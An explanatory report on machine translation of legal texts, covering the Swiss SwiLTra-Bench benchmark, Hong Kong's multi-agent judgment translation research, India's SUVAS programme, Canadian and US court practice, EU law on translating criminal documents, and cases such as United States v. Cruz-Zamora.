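*SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers can compare systems. It draws on a collection of more than 180,000 sets of matching Swiss legal texts. The research team included people from Swiss universities, the Federal Supreme Court and Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers.

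The collection has three parts, each with a different legal role:

- federal laws, which are binding in German, French and Italian, with some Romansh and English versions
- headnotes of the Federal Supreme Court's leading decisions, in German, French and Italian
- the court's press releases, which are only for information, in the same three languages

The researchers matched the laws paragraph by paragraph, using the numbering on the government's website, which is more reliable than using software to estimate which sentences correspond. They reserved whole laws and whole headnotes for testing, so their training data contained no other parts of those documents. The test set contains only 20 laws. The researchers favoured recent, short laws that exist in many languages and have an official abbreviation, a sign that lawyers cite them often, so long and obscure laws are underrepresented.

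The researchers compared dedicated translation systems, such as Google Translate and the open model MADLAD-400, with commercial and open large language models. They also fine-tuned 13 smaller open models on the Swiss texts. Fine-tuning raised the score of the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, from 70.3 to 82.8 out of 100 on GEMBA-MQM, an automatic metric in which GPT-4o marks the errors. Google Translate scored 53.2. The researchers did not test DeepL, the system the federal administration uses, so the benchmark offers no comparison with it.

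### The lawyers' ranking

Lawyers in the research team marked translations by the best system of each of four kinds. Most were doctoral students, and all had at least a bachelor's degree in Swiss law. For each text they saw the source, the official translation and the machine's version, and two of them marked it independently. (The paper gives the number of translations as 200 in one place and 400 in another.) They started from full marks and made deductions, shown here on a scale of 100:

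- 10 points for an unusual but correct legal term
- 20 points for a relevant term that was wrong or missing
- 40 points for a critical error, such as a reference to the wrong law

In one training example, a headnote about patents cited the patent act by its French abbreviation, LBI. The German machine translation cited BEHG, the stock exchange act, instead of PatG, and scored 60.

The table compares the lawyers' average marks with automatic scores from GEMBA-MQM. The automatic scores cover the whole test set, but the lawyers marked only a sample, so the order of the systems is more informative than the difference between the columns.

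| System | Laws, automatic | Laws, lawyers | Headnotes, automatic | Headnotes, lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 94.6 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| o1 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 93.5 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 80.8 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 84.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B | 85.1 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 71.8 |

The automatic score ranked OpenAI's o1 first for both types of text, while the lawyers preferred Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both. The lawyers' marks were identical in almost half the cases and differed by less than 30 points in 92%. The lawyers agreed more on laws than on headnotes.

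MADLAD-400 scored 12 points lower on headnotes than on laws, a far larger drop than the other systems had, probably because headnotes are usually longer. MADLAD-400 was built to translate short passages, which suits the short, standardized paragraphs of a statute. Translating a headnote requires keeping track of more context because it is longer and compresses a court's reasoning.

Press releases were longer still, and the researchers didn't test the translation systems or fine-tuned models on them. o1's GEMBA-MQM score fell to 64.6, but it scored higher on a measure of matching character sequences than it had on either of the other types of text. A whole press release has more room for error than one paragraph, so o1's individual sentences may not have been worse.

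Translation among German, French and Italian was about equally good in every direction. The best language models also translated well from Romansh, but every model did worse when translating into Romansh, some much worse. No lawyer marked the Romansh translations.

### When the automated judge disagrees

Lawyers' time is expensive, so the researchers built an automated judge, SwiLTra-Judge. It gives language models the lawyers' scoring rules and a few marked examples, then averages the models' scores. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the lawyers' marks, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. No other measure tested did as well. GEMBA-MQM reached 0.29, and METEOR, an older measure based on matching words, reached 0.16.

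The judge then scored every system on the full test set. It ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first for headnotes, o1 first for press releases and MADLAD-400 first for laws, although the differences at the top were small. The lawyers, however, gave MADLAD-400 the lowest average mark of the four for laws. The difference between MADLAD-400 and the fine-tuned Qwen model was well within the margin of error, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly ahead of both.

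Niklaus and colleagues conclude that specialised translation systems excel at translating laws. This conclusion is based mainly on the automatic scores, and the lawyers' marks don't support it. The automated judge marked many more texts than the lawyers did, but it is meant to predict what lawyers would say, so the lawyers' marks should carry more weight where the two conflict.

### Using a benchmark to choose a system

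A benchmark like this can help an institution draw up a shortlist by ruling out systems that are weak in a particular language or type of text. It can also show whether fine-tuning is worth the effort. But an office choosing a system in late 2026 should not rely on the 2025 ranking, because newer models have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. It would have to run the same texts through current systems. The official translations are all public, and some models may have been trained on them, so recent laws would make a fairer test.

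Like HTER, the average mark can hide rare, serious errors, even though the lawyers deducted more points for them. Suppose system A translates 95 paragraphs out of 100 perfectly but reverses a prohibition in the other five, while system B uses one unusual but correct term in every paragraph. If a reversed prohibition costs 40 points, the averages are:

- system A: (95 × 100 + 5 × 60) ÷ 100 = 98
- system B: 90

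System A wins, though most legal departments would prefer system B. An office should therefore count critical errors separately, which takes a large sample. If lawyers check 50 paragraphs and find no critical error, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (3 ÷ 50, a common rule of thumb for 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 paragraphs without finding any. A smaller test could focus on sentences with negations, exceptions, deadlines and references to other laws.

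Scoring laws paragraph by paragraph misses terms translated inconsistently from one paragraph to the next, because each paragraph can receive full marks on its own. The benchmark also doesn't measure how long a translator needs to find and correct the errors, which determines whether the system saves time.

An office may not be allowed to use the translation system with the highest score. When the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) evaluated systems for the Canton of Bern in 2026, it also looked at costs, links to existing software and whether the canton could run a system on its own servers. If staff are forbidden to use a commercial system for files with personal data, a fine-tuned open model on local servers may be more useful, even if it translates less well. The Canton of Zurich's *Machine Translation* describes trials in a commercial register and an integration office, and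 concludes that human translators remain indispensable for official documents.

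## Courts that translate their judgments: Hong Kong, India and Canada

Courts in India have used machine translation to publish well over 100,000 judgments in Hindi and other Indian languages. People check the translations, and the English original prevails. In Hong Kong, similar technology is still a university project, and most case law exists only in English. Canada's federal courts must issue their decisions in both English and French, and the translated version takes effect alongside the original.

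### Why most Hong Kong case law is only in English

Hong Kong kept its common law system when it returned to China in 1997, and its Basic Law allows the courts to use both Chinese and English. The government had all the statutes translated in time for the handover. *Solving the Unsolvable* (Sin, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as 514 ordinances and about 10 million words.

In a common law system, much of the law is in earlier judgments. Hong Kong lawyers cite judgments from their own courts and from England, Australia and other common law countries, and nearly all of these judgments are in English. Henry Litton, a former judge of Hong Kong's highest court, the Court of Final Appeal, wrote in 2022 that there was "no conceivable way" to translate most of them.

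Earlier attempts were small. Before the handover, legal scholars condensed the cases on contract and criminal law into short bilingual digests, but lawyers often disagree about which principle a case stands for. A government subcommittee set up in 1998 started with 33 important precedents, and official translators translated 25 of them in three months. Sin and colleagues found no trace of the subcommittee's work after its first report.

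The Hong Kong Judiciary told legislators in 2003 that translating every judgment would be "unnecessary, unrealistic and not cost-effective", and that a translated judgment has no legal status because only the original is authentic. The courts' own translators would translate some judgments in full, and a legal publisher would produce Chinese excerpts from the judgments that lawyers cite most. Three books of excerpts followed, the last in 2006.

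A trial in Chinese can therefore depend on a precedent in English. A barrister usually reads out the English passage and then argues about it in Chinese or a mixture of the two. A party who reads only Chinese can follow the argument but can't check whether the precedent supports it.

Sin and colleagues reject the claim that full translation is unnecessary, partly because nobody can predict which judgments will matter. Lawyers overlooked the 1941 English case *Thompson v Cremin* until a scholar came across it in 1952. This is a good reason not to exclude any judgment from translation permanently, but a weaker reason to translate them all in advance. A court could instead have a judgment translated when someone wants to cite it, which machine translation makes much more practical.

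### A platform with three machine roles and a human editor

In 2020 the team applied for a research grant to build a translation platform for judgments, and received about HK$1.2 million. The team began with NiuTrans, a neural engine from Northeastern University in China. The researchers wanted the engine to learn from translators' corrections, but they could not retrain it through the NiuTrans service. In October 2023 they switched to large language models.

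The platform now works as follows:

1. The user chooses the models and a glossary, which by default is the one published by Hong Kong's Department of Justice. The software then divides the judgment into paragraphs.
2. A model in the role of "Translator" drafts each paragraph. It receives five neighbouring paragraphs with their translations as examples.
3. A model in the role of "Annotator" marks errors in the draft, using 30 categories drawn up by experts in translating Hong Kong judgments.
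4. A model in the role of "Proofreader" revises the draft in response to those marks.
5. A human translator post-edits the result, and the platform stores the corrected text as an example for later translations.

GPT-3.5 Turbo filled all three machine roles in the team's tests, and only the instructions differed. The Annotator may therefore miss an error for the same reason the Translator made it, so the human editor still has to compare the whole translation with the English.

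The team tested the system on one criminal appeal, FACC 1/2021. On xCOMET-XL, an automatic measure from 0 to 1, the Translator alone scored 0.22 without examples and 0.84 with five. Adding the other two roles raised the score to 0.87. The 0.22 is surprisingly low for GPT-3.5, which translates ordinary Chinese competently, so some of the gain may have come from fixing a problem other than bad translation.

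Experts in legal translation also rated 25 sentences, each out of 10. The three-role system averaged 9.39 and GPT-4o alone averaged 9.04. When a human expert marked the errors in place of the Annotator, the average was 9.30. The paper concludes that the system's translations were better than human ones, but it reports scores only for machine translations, one set of which used human annotation.

When the Annotator and Proofreader revised a translation for three or five rounds, its meaning often drifted from the English. In each round, a model may rewrite a sentence that was already correct, so more machine checking does not necessarily make a translation safer.

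### The TransLaw experiment

Two members of the team later built a more elaborate system, *TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026), which divides the work among seven roles. One splits the judgment into sentences and manages the process, one looks up legal terms in the Department of Justice glossary, and one translates. The other four review the draft for meaning, terms, citations and style. The software revises each sentence until the reviewers have no more comments or it reaches a set limit. In the tests, this took at most three rounds.

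Xuan and Kit published a collection of 344 judgments from Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal, dated 1997 to 2022, with professional translations, for training and testing machine translation. It contains 11,099 sentence pairs, the longest over 700 words.

They tried 13 language models, first as a single translator and then in all seven roles. The table gives xCOMET-XL scores, here out of 100, for four of the models.

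| Model | Single translator | TransLaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 65.6 | 81.9 |
| ChatLaw-13B | 58.5 | 76.3 |

Every model gained 15 to 18 points with TransLaw. Even ChatLaw-13B, the weakest, scored higher with TransLaw than GPT-4o did alone. The two ChatLaw models came eleventh and last, although they were built for legal work. Xuan and Kit suspect that the general models underlying ChatLaw were too weak. All 13 models are old by the standards of late 2026, so TransLaw's effect is more informative than the ranking.

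The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. With Qwen-14B, removing the glossary lowered the score by 4.8 points, more than removing any of the four reviewers. Removing the reviewer that checks for omissions and reversed meanings lowered it by 3.1 points, and removing the style reviewer lowered it by 0.9. A court that wants better machine translations could therefore start with a good glossary, which is much simpler to add than seven models working together.

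Ten certified legal translators then compared three Chinese versions of FACC 1/2021, without knowing which was which: the official translation, one by GPT-4o alone and one by TransLaw using GPT-4o. They gave marks out of 10 for accuracy of legal meaning (A), coherence (C) and style (S), which the researchers combined as follows:

overall score = 0.6 × A + 0.3 × C + 0.1 × S

TransLaw came first for accuracy and overall. The official translation was better on coherence and style. Changing the weights hardly affected the overall scores.

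Translators found the machine's version more accurate than the official one, but the result comes from a single judgment, and an average mark can hide a serious error. If the official translation was less accurate, the automatic scores are also harder to interpret, because they are calculated using official translations as the correct answer. Sin and colleagues had already noticed that the official Chinese version of this judgment translates the word "judgment" in two ways, neither of which is the standard term.

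All four machine reviewers missed an error in one passage that Xuan and Kit reproduce. Where the English refers to "anti-China forces" in Hong Kong, TransLaw's version has "some anti-China forces", which an evaluator marked as a change of meaning. The passage appears to come from a speech to China's national legislature, so the correct Chinese already existed. As with quotations at the Court of Justice of the European Union, the right method is to find the original wording, which a better translation engine would not do.

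### What it would cost, and who uses it

Translating the 11,585 words of FACC 1/2021 cost about 35 US cents with TransLaw. Xuan and Kit compare this with a human translation at 12 cents a word and with machine translation followed by human editing at 4 cents a word:

- human translation: 11,585 × $0.12 = $1,390.20
- machine translation and editing: $0.35 + 11,585 × $0.04 = $463.75

This would save two thirds of the cost only if editing took a third as much paid work as translating. In 2018, the Commission's Polish translators processed 0.32 words per second when post-editing and 0.22 when translating from scratch. At those speeds, and with payment by the hour, the cost would fall by only 31%, from $1,390.20 to about $956.

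These systems are all research projects. Sin and colleagues call their platform a prototype, and neither paper reports that Hong Kong's Judiciary uses these systems. (TransLaw's instructions describe the models as working for the Department of Justice or the Judiciary, but this is role-play.) For now, Sin and colleagues suggest that a litigant who wants to cite an English precedent in a Chinese trial could translate it on the platform and submit the translation in advance. The court's translators would then check it, as they already do with other translations.

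### India's SUVAS

India's Supreme Court writes its judgments in English, which many of the people affected by them can't read. In November 2019 it launched SUVAS, short for Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software (*vidhik anuvaad* is Hindi for "legal translation"). The software began with nine languages, according to Supreme Court Observer, a website that follows the court. It now covers 18, according to *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), by the government's Press Information Bureau. Anyone can read the translations for free on e-SCR, the online edition of the court's official reports.

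The court first chose 14 types of case, including labour, rent, land acquisition, family and criminal cases. According to Supreme Court Observer, the court reasoned that the litigants in these cases mostly belong to the lower or middle classes and often don't know English well.

Progress was slow at first. By the end of January 2023 the website had 2,283 translations, compared with 34,015 judgments in English. A later count, in a news report reposted by WebJosh, gave these totals for the five most common languages:

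| Language | Translated Supreme Court judgments |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 22,396 |
| Punjabi | 3,572 |
| Kannada | 1,899 |
| Tamil | 1,172 |
| Gujarati | 1,112 |

By 27 September 2024 there were 36,302 translations into Hindi and 37,661 into all the other languages combined, according to a government reply in the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024). The Hindi total exceeds the number of English judgments on the website in early 2023, so Hindi readers probably have nearly all the reported judgments. Speakers of the other languages have far fewer, about 2,200 per language if the translations were spread evenly over 17 languages.

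India's high courts, the highest courts in its states, also translate their judgments. In September 2024, nine of them had a total of 12,629 judgments in Hindi. LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026) reports that two years later the high court of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, had 1 lakh (100,000).

In September 2026 the Supreme Court also launched a public information service in Hindi. It offers important verdicts and case summaries, according to The New Indian Express's *‘For common cause’* (2026). Business Standard's *SC launches Hindi information service 'Jan Soochna Seva' on Hindi Diwas* (2026) reports that other languages will follow. A summary may help a litigant more than a full translation, because most people want to know what the court decided and what they have to do next.

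### Who checks 100,000 judgments

Committees of the Supreme Court and the high courts oversee the quality of the translations. In 2023 retired high court judges and law clerks worked on the machine's output, and by late 2024 the high courts had been asked to appoint their own translators. In July 2026 the Allahabad court advertised for "vetters" to check its AI translations. Retired judicial officers from the state, advocates and law graduates could apply (Malhotra 2026, *Call For Applications*).

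These people know the law, which helps them catch wrong legal terms, but they have a lot to read. At one hour per judgment, vetting 100,000 judgments would take one person about 57 years of full-time work at 1,750 hours a year. Comparing a long judgment sentence by sentence would take much more than an hour. The courts do not appear to have published how long vetters spend on each judgment or how many errors remain.

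An early plan underestimated this work. A Supreme Court official told ThePrint that the court wanted the software to be more than 90% accurate and that people would deal with the remaining 10%. But the software doesn't mark its errors, so someone has to check the whole translation against the English to find them.

The same official said that the court did not want to issue translations with a disclaimer, but at least one high court has done so. The Calcutta High Court attaches a notice to a translated judgment saying that it may be used only to help the litigant understand the case. The English version is authentic "for all practical and official purposes", including enforcing the judgment. In the terms used for EU texts, the translated judgment is an information-only translation, even if a retired judge has checked all of it.

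### How "leave granted" became a holiday

Many Supreme Court judgments begin with the words "Leave granted", where "leave" means permission. Someone who wants to appeal to the court often has to ask for special permission first, and the court can refuse without giving reasons. Once it grants leave, the request becomes a full appeal and the court has to deliver a reasoned judgment.

Justice K.V. Viswanathan of India's Supreme Court used AI to see how his first judgment there would read in Hindi. It translated the opening words, "Leave granted", as *chutti swikriti*, meaning that the litigant's holiday had been approved. He told this story at an arbitration conference, according to *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026) from the legal news site Bar and Bench. The site's *Flip side of AI translation* reports that he had already told it in court.

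The earlier occasion was a hearing on 12 August 2024. Dhumale (2024) reports in *Supreme Court Highlights Errors Of Artificial Intelligence* that the judges had found mistakes in documents translated from Hindi into English. Justice B.R. Gavai added that he had seen the phrase translated as *avkaash sweekrit*, which also means that someone's time off has been approved. None of these reports names the software, so the error can't be attributed to SUVAS.

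The mistake arises because, in ordinary English, employers grant leave to employees. If an engine is trained mostly on general text, that meaning will appear in its training data far more often than the legal one, so the engine gives the holiday a higher probability. The phrase is also a complete sentence, so an engine that translates each sentence separately has only two words to go on, and both fit a holiday. A human translator would know that a court was speaking and use a Hindi word for permission, such as *anumati*.

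This is also one of the easiest errors to prevent, because the phrase recurs constantly and a single glossary entry would correct it in thousands of judgments. A translation memory would work too, as long as the first translation stored in it was right. Readers are also likely to notice the mistake, because approving a holiday makes no sense in a Supreme Court judgment. An engine that turned "leave refused" into "leave granted" would do far more damage, because the Hindi would make sense and readers would have little reason to suspect an error.

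### Canada: the translation also counts

Under Canada's Official Languages Act, the federal courts must make their final decisions, including the reasons, available in English and French. The two versions must appear together if the decision settles a legal question of general public interest or importance, or if the parties used both languages in the proceedings. In other cases, or when waiting for a translation would cause hardship or injustice, the court may issue one version first and the other as soon as possible.

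The later version takes effect from the same moment as the first, which makes it much closer to an authentic text than a Hindi translation from Allahabad or a Chinese one from Hong Kong. A ruling issued in English in March can therefore bind a French-speaking company from March, even if the French version appears in September. Faster translation would be a real improvement, but an error such as a missing "not" in the French version would be an error in an official decision.

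Quebec has stricter rules on timing. Since June 2024, provincial law has required courts to release a French version at the same time as any written English judgment that ends a case or is of public interest. Waiting for a translation can therefore delay the judgment, which gives courts an obvious reason to try machine translation.

Canada's Federal Court, which hears immigration and patent cases among others, promised in December 2023 not to use AI in making its decisions without first consulting the public. It has also tried using AI to translate decisions, which is a different use because the judge has already settled the result and the reasons. The translation has legal effect, so someone who knows both languages and the law needs to compare it with the original before publication.

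In addition to official translations, Canadian legal professionals, including some who are not translators, use machine translation and other AI tools on legal texts themselves. A lawyer in Toronto who can't wait for the official English version of a French decision can get a rough translation in seconds, but risks continuing to work from it after the official version appears.

A duty to treat English and French equally can reduce access to judgments, as it did at the Supreme Court of Canada. The court now publishes its judgments in both languages at the same time, but about 6,000 from before 1970 had never been translated. In November 2024, during a dispute over the missing translations, the court removed those judgments from its website. They remained available elsewhere, but removing them did not help French-speaking readers. With machine translations marked as unofficial, those readers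 could at least have learned what the judgments were about.

### Is an imperfect translation better than none?

Most of these readers cannot get a careful human translation of every judgment. An Indian tenant who reads only Hindi can either read a machine translation that someone has probably checked or rely on a lawyer to explain the English judgment. Hong Kong's policy avoids misleading anyone with a bad translation, but it leaves people dependent on lawyers for much of the law that governs them. The case for publishing imperfect translations is therefore strong, provided that readers don't rely on them for purposes that need a more accurate translation.

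A notice like Calcutta's is a weak way to ensure this, because it directs readers to an English text that they need the translation to understand. It also fits badly with the purpose of the programme. D.Y. Chandrachud, then chief justice of the Supreme Court, justified the programme by saying that the "niceties of English" would not help rural lawyers. Lawyers read judgments to advise clients or argue cases, and they will use the translation for that despite the notice at the end.

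Judges of India's Supreme Court may also have to read trial court judgments in English translation, because many trial courts work in a regional language. In October 2025 two of the judges criticised a poor translation of a trial court's judgment in a civil appeal and stressed that in law every word and comma matters, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Deplores Poor English Translation Of Trial Court Judgment* (2025). The report does not attribute the translation to a machine, but the case shows that even the country's highest court may have to work from a translation it considers unreliable.

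Courts could reduce the risk by concentrating their checks on the most important part of each translation. For a litigant, that is usually the order at the end, which sets out who won, what each side has to do or pay, and by when. Spending five minutes on the order in each of Allahabad's 100,000 judgments would take a vetter about 8,300 hours, or less than five years of full-time work instead of 57. The court could publish the rest of each translation beside the English, marked as unchecked.

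A translation error in the reasoning could still mislead a lawyer who cites the judgment in another case. But few judgments are cited, and the lawyer can tell the court in advance which passages they plan to cite. Someone could then check those passages against the original before the hearing, much as Sin and colleagues propose for English precedents in Hong Kong.

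## Machine translation for people before the courts

Courts also have to provide documents such as forms, notices, orders and evidence for people who do not speak their language. In the United States, the main guidance for state courts allows machine translation of legal documents only as a draft for a professional translator to review. Orange County, California, has built its own tool and now uses it for long reports in child protection cases. EU law gives suspects a right to a translation of the essential documents in their case but does not specify whether a machine may produce the translation.

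### US guidance: a draft for a translator

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit organisation that advises US state courts, published Grace Spulak's *Machine Translation: Considerations and Cautions for Courts* in 2025. Courts that receive federal money may not discriminate by national origin, a rule that protects people with limited English. Spulak concludes that these courts must give such people information equivalent to what English speakers get.

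She would let courts use machine translation to draft forms, instructions and transcripts if a professional legal translator reviews the result. Raw output is acceptable only for simple exchanges outside the courtroom, such as directions to the toilets. Even directions can be risky, because someone sent to the wrong courtroom may miss a hearing.

The US Department of Justice strongly discourages unreviewed machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added". Spulak still wants a professional translator to write a disclaimer for every machine translation and to tell readers in it that they can ask for a human translation.

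Little evidence exists on how accurately machines translate court documents, so Spulak partly relies on a 2021 study of hospital discharge instructions. Google Translate was accurate in 94% of cases for Spanish, 82% for Chinese, 68% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Those figures are old and come from medical documents, but the gap between languages is likely to matter in court too. A 2025 study of legal documents that ChatGPT translated into Arabic found imprecise terms and trouble with long sentences, which left it unclear who was responsible for what.

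Spulak recommends that courts consider training an engine on their own terminology. NCSC staff watched one pilot in which the software kept translating "court" as a place to play sport. The public was confused, and the court's employees didn't understand why, because they could not read the translation.

Only one of eleven states that answered an NCSC survey used machine translation, and only for English captions at hearings. The survey probably missed much of the use, because dozens of courts in California had been using a translation app for years.

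### Orange County's own tool

Orange County Superior Court's system, the Court Application for Translation (CAT), translates into Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages most in demand there after English. The court first adapted Microsoft's Azure translator, using legal glossaries and its own translated forms and notices.

The first phase covered brochures, other educational material and video scripts. Certified language professionals reviewed 113 sections between October 2024 and April 2025, with these results, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts*:

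| Language | No changes needed | Minor corrections | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 57% | 39% | 4% |

The court's reviewers had to correct more than twice as many Vietnamese sections as Spanish ones, but the BLEU scores were much closer, at 66.21 for Spanish and 63.71 for Vietnamese. The scores alone would not have revealed the difference in corrections, which the Cyberjustice Laboratory attributes to a shortage of good Vietnamese training material.

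The court then tried a large language model. In *Court Application for Translation (CAT)*, Sanchez and Howard (2025) report that a certified Spanish translator compared its output with Azure's without knowing which was which. The language model averaged 3.75 out of 5 and Azure 2.80. The scale ran from "incoherent" to "fluent and natural", so it measured how well the Spanish read, not whether it was accurate. In a separate test, another language model compared 400 translations with official ones and gave the two systems closer scores, 3.85 and 3.58.

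The second phase is much riskier. Juvenile dependency cases decide whether a child who may have been abused or neglected should stay with their parents, and the case reports often run to more than 75 pages. Interpreters had been reading these reports aloud in the parents' language. The court planned to start in mid-September 2025 with one courtroom and one type of report. But after what Sanchez and Howard, the court's chief operations and information officers, call an "interpreter crisis", it introduced the tool in every dependency courtroom, for all reports, on 21 August.

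The court had tested the tool on sample reports, but Sanchez and Howard do not describe anyone reviewing each translation before a parent reads it. They list page limits, system capacity, testing and staff training among the lessons. Their slides give no count of translation errors in the dependency reports.

The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* credits the project with cost savings and faster turnaround but gives no figures for either. The one published measure of time is that an interpreter needs three to four hours for a report, which the Cyberjustice Laboratory describes as typically over 100 pages. That is plausible for reading aloud but far too fast for a careful written translation. At 300 words a page, 100 pages contain 30,000 words. The Commission's Polish translators post-edited 0.32 words per second in 2018, and at that speed a report would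 take:

30,000 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 93,750 seconds, or about 26 hours

Newer software should need less correction, but someone still has to check a 100-page translation against the original. The tool therefore saves interpreters' time mainly if nobody checks the whole report. It has an advantage over an interpreter reading the report aloud, because the parent gets a text to reread and discuss with a lawyer. An interpreter can also make mistakes, and without a written translation nobody can go back and find them.

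### Reporting an error

Spulak wants every court that uses machine translation to have a grievance procedure. The procedure should set out how to complain, who decides, what evidence they consider and what remedies the court can offer. Courts should also keep both the original and the translation so that people can investigate errors.

A California court rule in force since 2018 already requires every county court to accept complaints about its language services, including its own translations. Orange County Superior Court's *Language Access Services Complaint and Feedback Form* is available in six languages. The National Center for State Courts recommends giving readers of machine translations a way to report errors.

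A complaint procedure only catches errors that somebody notices. From about 2020, at least 32 California courts used a translation app at counters and self-help centres, mostly for spoken exchanges, though people could also type. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from legal aid and community groups, examines records of these exchanges. In one, a person explaining that they could not get a licence for another three months typed *diguay*, a phonetic Spanish spelling of "DUI" (driving under the influence). The app left the word untranslated, and the clerk replied with a deadline for bringing in the licence. The app then mistranslated the date as a time of day.

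In another exchange, the app translated a Punjabi speaker's "I do not have so much money" as "I have so much money". The clerk had no reason to doubt the English, and the speaker presumably could not check it.

The groups chose these examples to support their case, so the examples don't show how often the app made such mistakes, and nobody seems able to supply that figure. According to the letter, a June 2025 NCSC presentation showed that staff had reviewed some of the Spanish exchanges but none in other languages. The courts reportedly stopped using the app in April 2026. That August, 35 organisations asked California's courts to suspend automated translation, according to California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates call on CA Judicial Council to suspend automated translations* (2026). They want a qualified person to approve any machine translation before it reaches the public. The US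 Commission on Civil Rights had called for human review in a report that May.

Courts could learn more by having a translator check a random sample of translations in each language every month than by relying on complaints. Readers who know the least English complain the least, so a court that judges translations by complaints may rate the worst ones highest.

### What EU law requires

Directive 2010/64 gives suspects and defendants who do not understand the language of criminal proceedings a right to written translations of essential documents within a reasonable time. Essential documents always include any decision depriving the person of liberty, any charge or indictment, and any judgment. The authorities decide case by case whether other documents are essential, and the suspect or their lawyer can ask for more documents to be translated.

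The translation must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, which means the person knows the case against them and can defend themselves. The Directive sets no score or error limit. A defendant can challenge a refusal to translate and complain if a translation does not meet this standard.

The right to complain is of little use if the deadline passes before the person knows about the right. *Consequences of the Lack to Interpretation/Translation to Acts Ancillary to Criminal Proceedings* (Wahl, 2022) discusses a case about Portuguese rules in which the Court of Justice held that the time limit cannot start before the defendant has been told about the right in a language they understand. The documents in that case had not been translated at all. A defendant with a fluent but wrong translation is in a harder position, because they believe they already know what the document contains.

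The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether a machine translation can satisfy the Directive. The fullest argument that it can is in *Lost in Translation*, a 2024 article by Kiejnich-Kruk, a Polish judge and legal scholar. She accepts that the legislators had human translators in mind, since the Directive calls for member states to set up registers of qualified translators. But she argues that the word "translation" describes a result, whoever or whatever produces it, and that the Court gives great weight to a law's purpose, which here is for defendants to understand their case. In her view, an accurate and understandable machine translation achieves this even if its style is poor, provided that the authority can verify its quality.

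Cost is part of her reasoning. Polish authorities charged almost 47,000 foreigners with crimes in five months of 2023, and translators of rare languages are hard to find. She wants the justice ministry to develop its own software, but thinks police and courts may already use publicly available programs if they remove personal data first.

Her interpretation of the Directive is reasonable, but the checks she proposes are weak. She would accept a check by an official with B1 in the defendant's language, an intermediate level at which a person can follow the main points on familiar topics. Such a person could easily overlook a wrong legal term or an omitted exception in an indictment. She also suggests comparing the output of two programs, but both can make the same error. The official who checks the translation may also work for the police or prosecution. An official who knows what the charge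 is supposed to mean may read that meaning into an ambiguous sentence.

### Summonses and arrest warrants

Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reports a criminal case in which a Russian man received a summons in Dutch with a clumsy Google Translate version and did not come to the hearing. An interpreter told the court that the software had mistranslated *voorkomen*, which can mean "to appear in court" or "to prevent", as "to prevent". It had also translated *stukken*, the case documents, as "pieces", as in pieces of cheese. The judge noted that the man had received a document, but in a language he did not know.

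A summons has to tell the recipient to appear, and this translation got the word "appear" wrong. Nobody could tell whether the man would have come if it had been correct. If the translation is the only text the recipient can read, the error is hard to separate from its consequences.

The risk is greater under a European arrest warrant, which one EU country uses to ask another to arrest and surrender someone. The Directive entitles the person to a written translation of the warrant if they do not understand its language. Fair Trials points out in its *EAW defence toolkit* (2022) that the person probably speaks neither the language of the proceedings nor that of their lawyer. The lawyer may also be unable to read the original warrant, and so unable to check whether the translation gives the right offence or sentence. There seems to be no reported ruling on a raw machine translation of a warrant,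 or of a European investigation order, which one country uses to ask another to gather evidence.

The European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone arrested to be told the reasons promptly in a language they understand. *Identifying written translation in criminal proceedings as a separate right* traces how the European Court of Human Rights has extended such guarantees to written documents.

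### United States v. Cruz-Zamora

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper named Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving with a suspended registration. Wolting spoke no Spanish and Cruz-Zamora very little English. In the patrol car, Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen and answered aloud. Wolting eventually asked to search the car and found about 14 pounds (6 kg) of methamphetamine and cocaine.

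US police can search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the prosecution has to prove that the consent was clear and voluntary. The US District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* of June 2018 excluded the drugs as evidence because the prosecution had not proved this.

Wolting said he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate rendered the first as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The verb *buscar* means to look for something, and the same program translated the question back into English as "Can I find the car". Cruz-Zamora had answered "yeah, yeah, go", but moments earlier he had said he did not understand. A professional interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times that he said so.

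The camera in the patrol car had recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers, but nobody had saved what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen, so the judge could not be sure which question Cruz-Zamora was answering when he said "yeah."

The prosecution argued that Wolting had relied on the translation in good faith. It added that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter either. This is a fair point, but an interpreter can notice confusion and rephrase the question, while the software had only the typed words. The judge held that an officer could reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or destination, but not for consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when more reliable options existed. (Wolting had testified that he did not know a live translator was available to him.)

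A federal court in Texas had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *United States v. Salas Antuna*, where an officer used almost the same Spanish phrase. That officer had first asked in English and pointed at the boot, and the driver had opened it. The driver's reaction was evidence that he had understood, whatever the quality of the Spanish.

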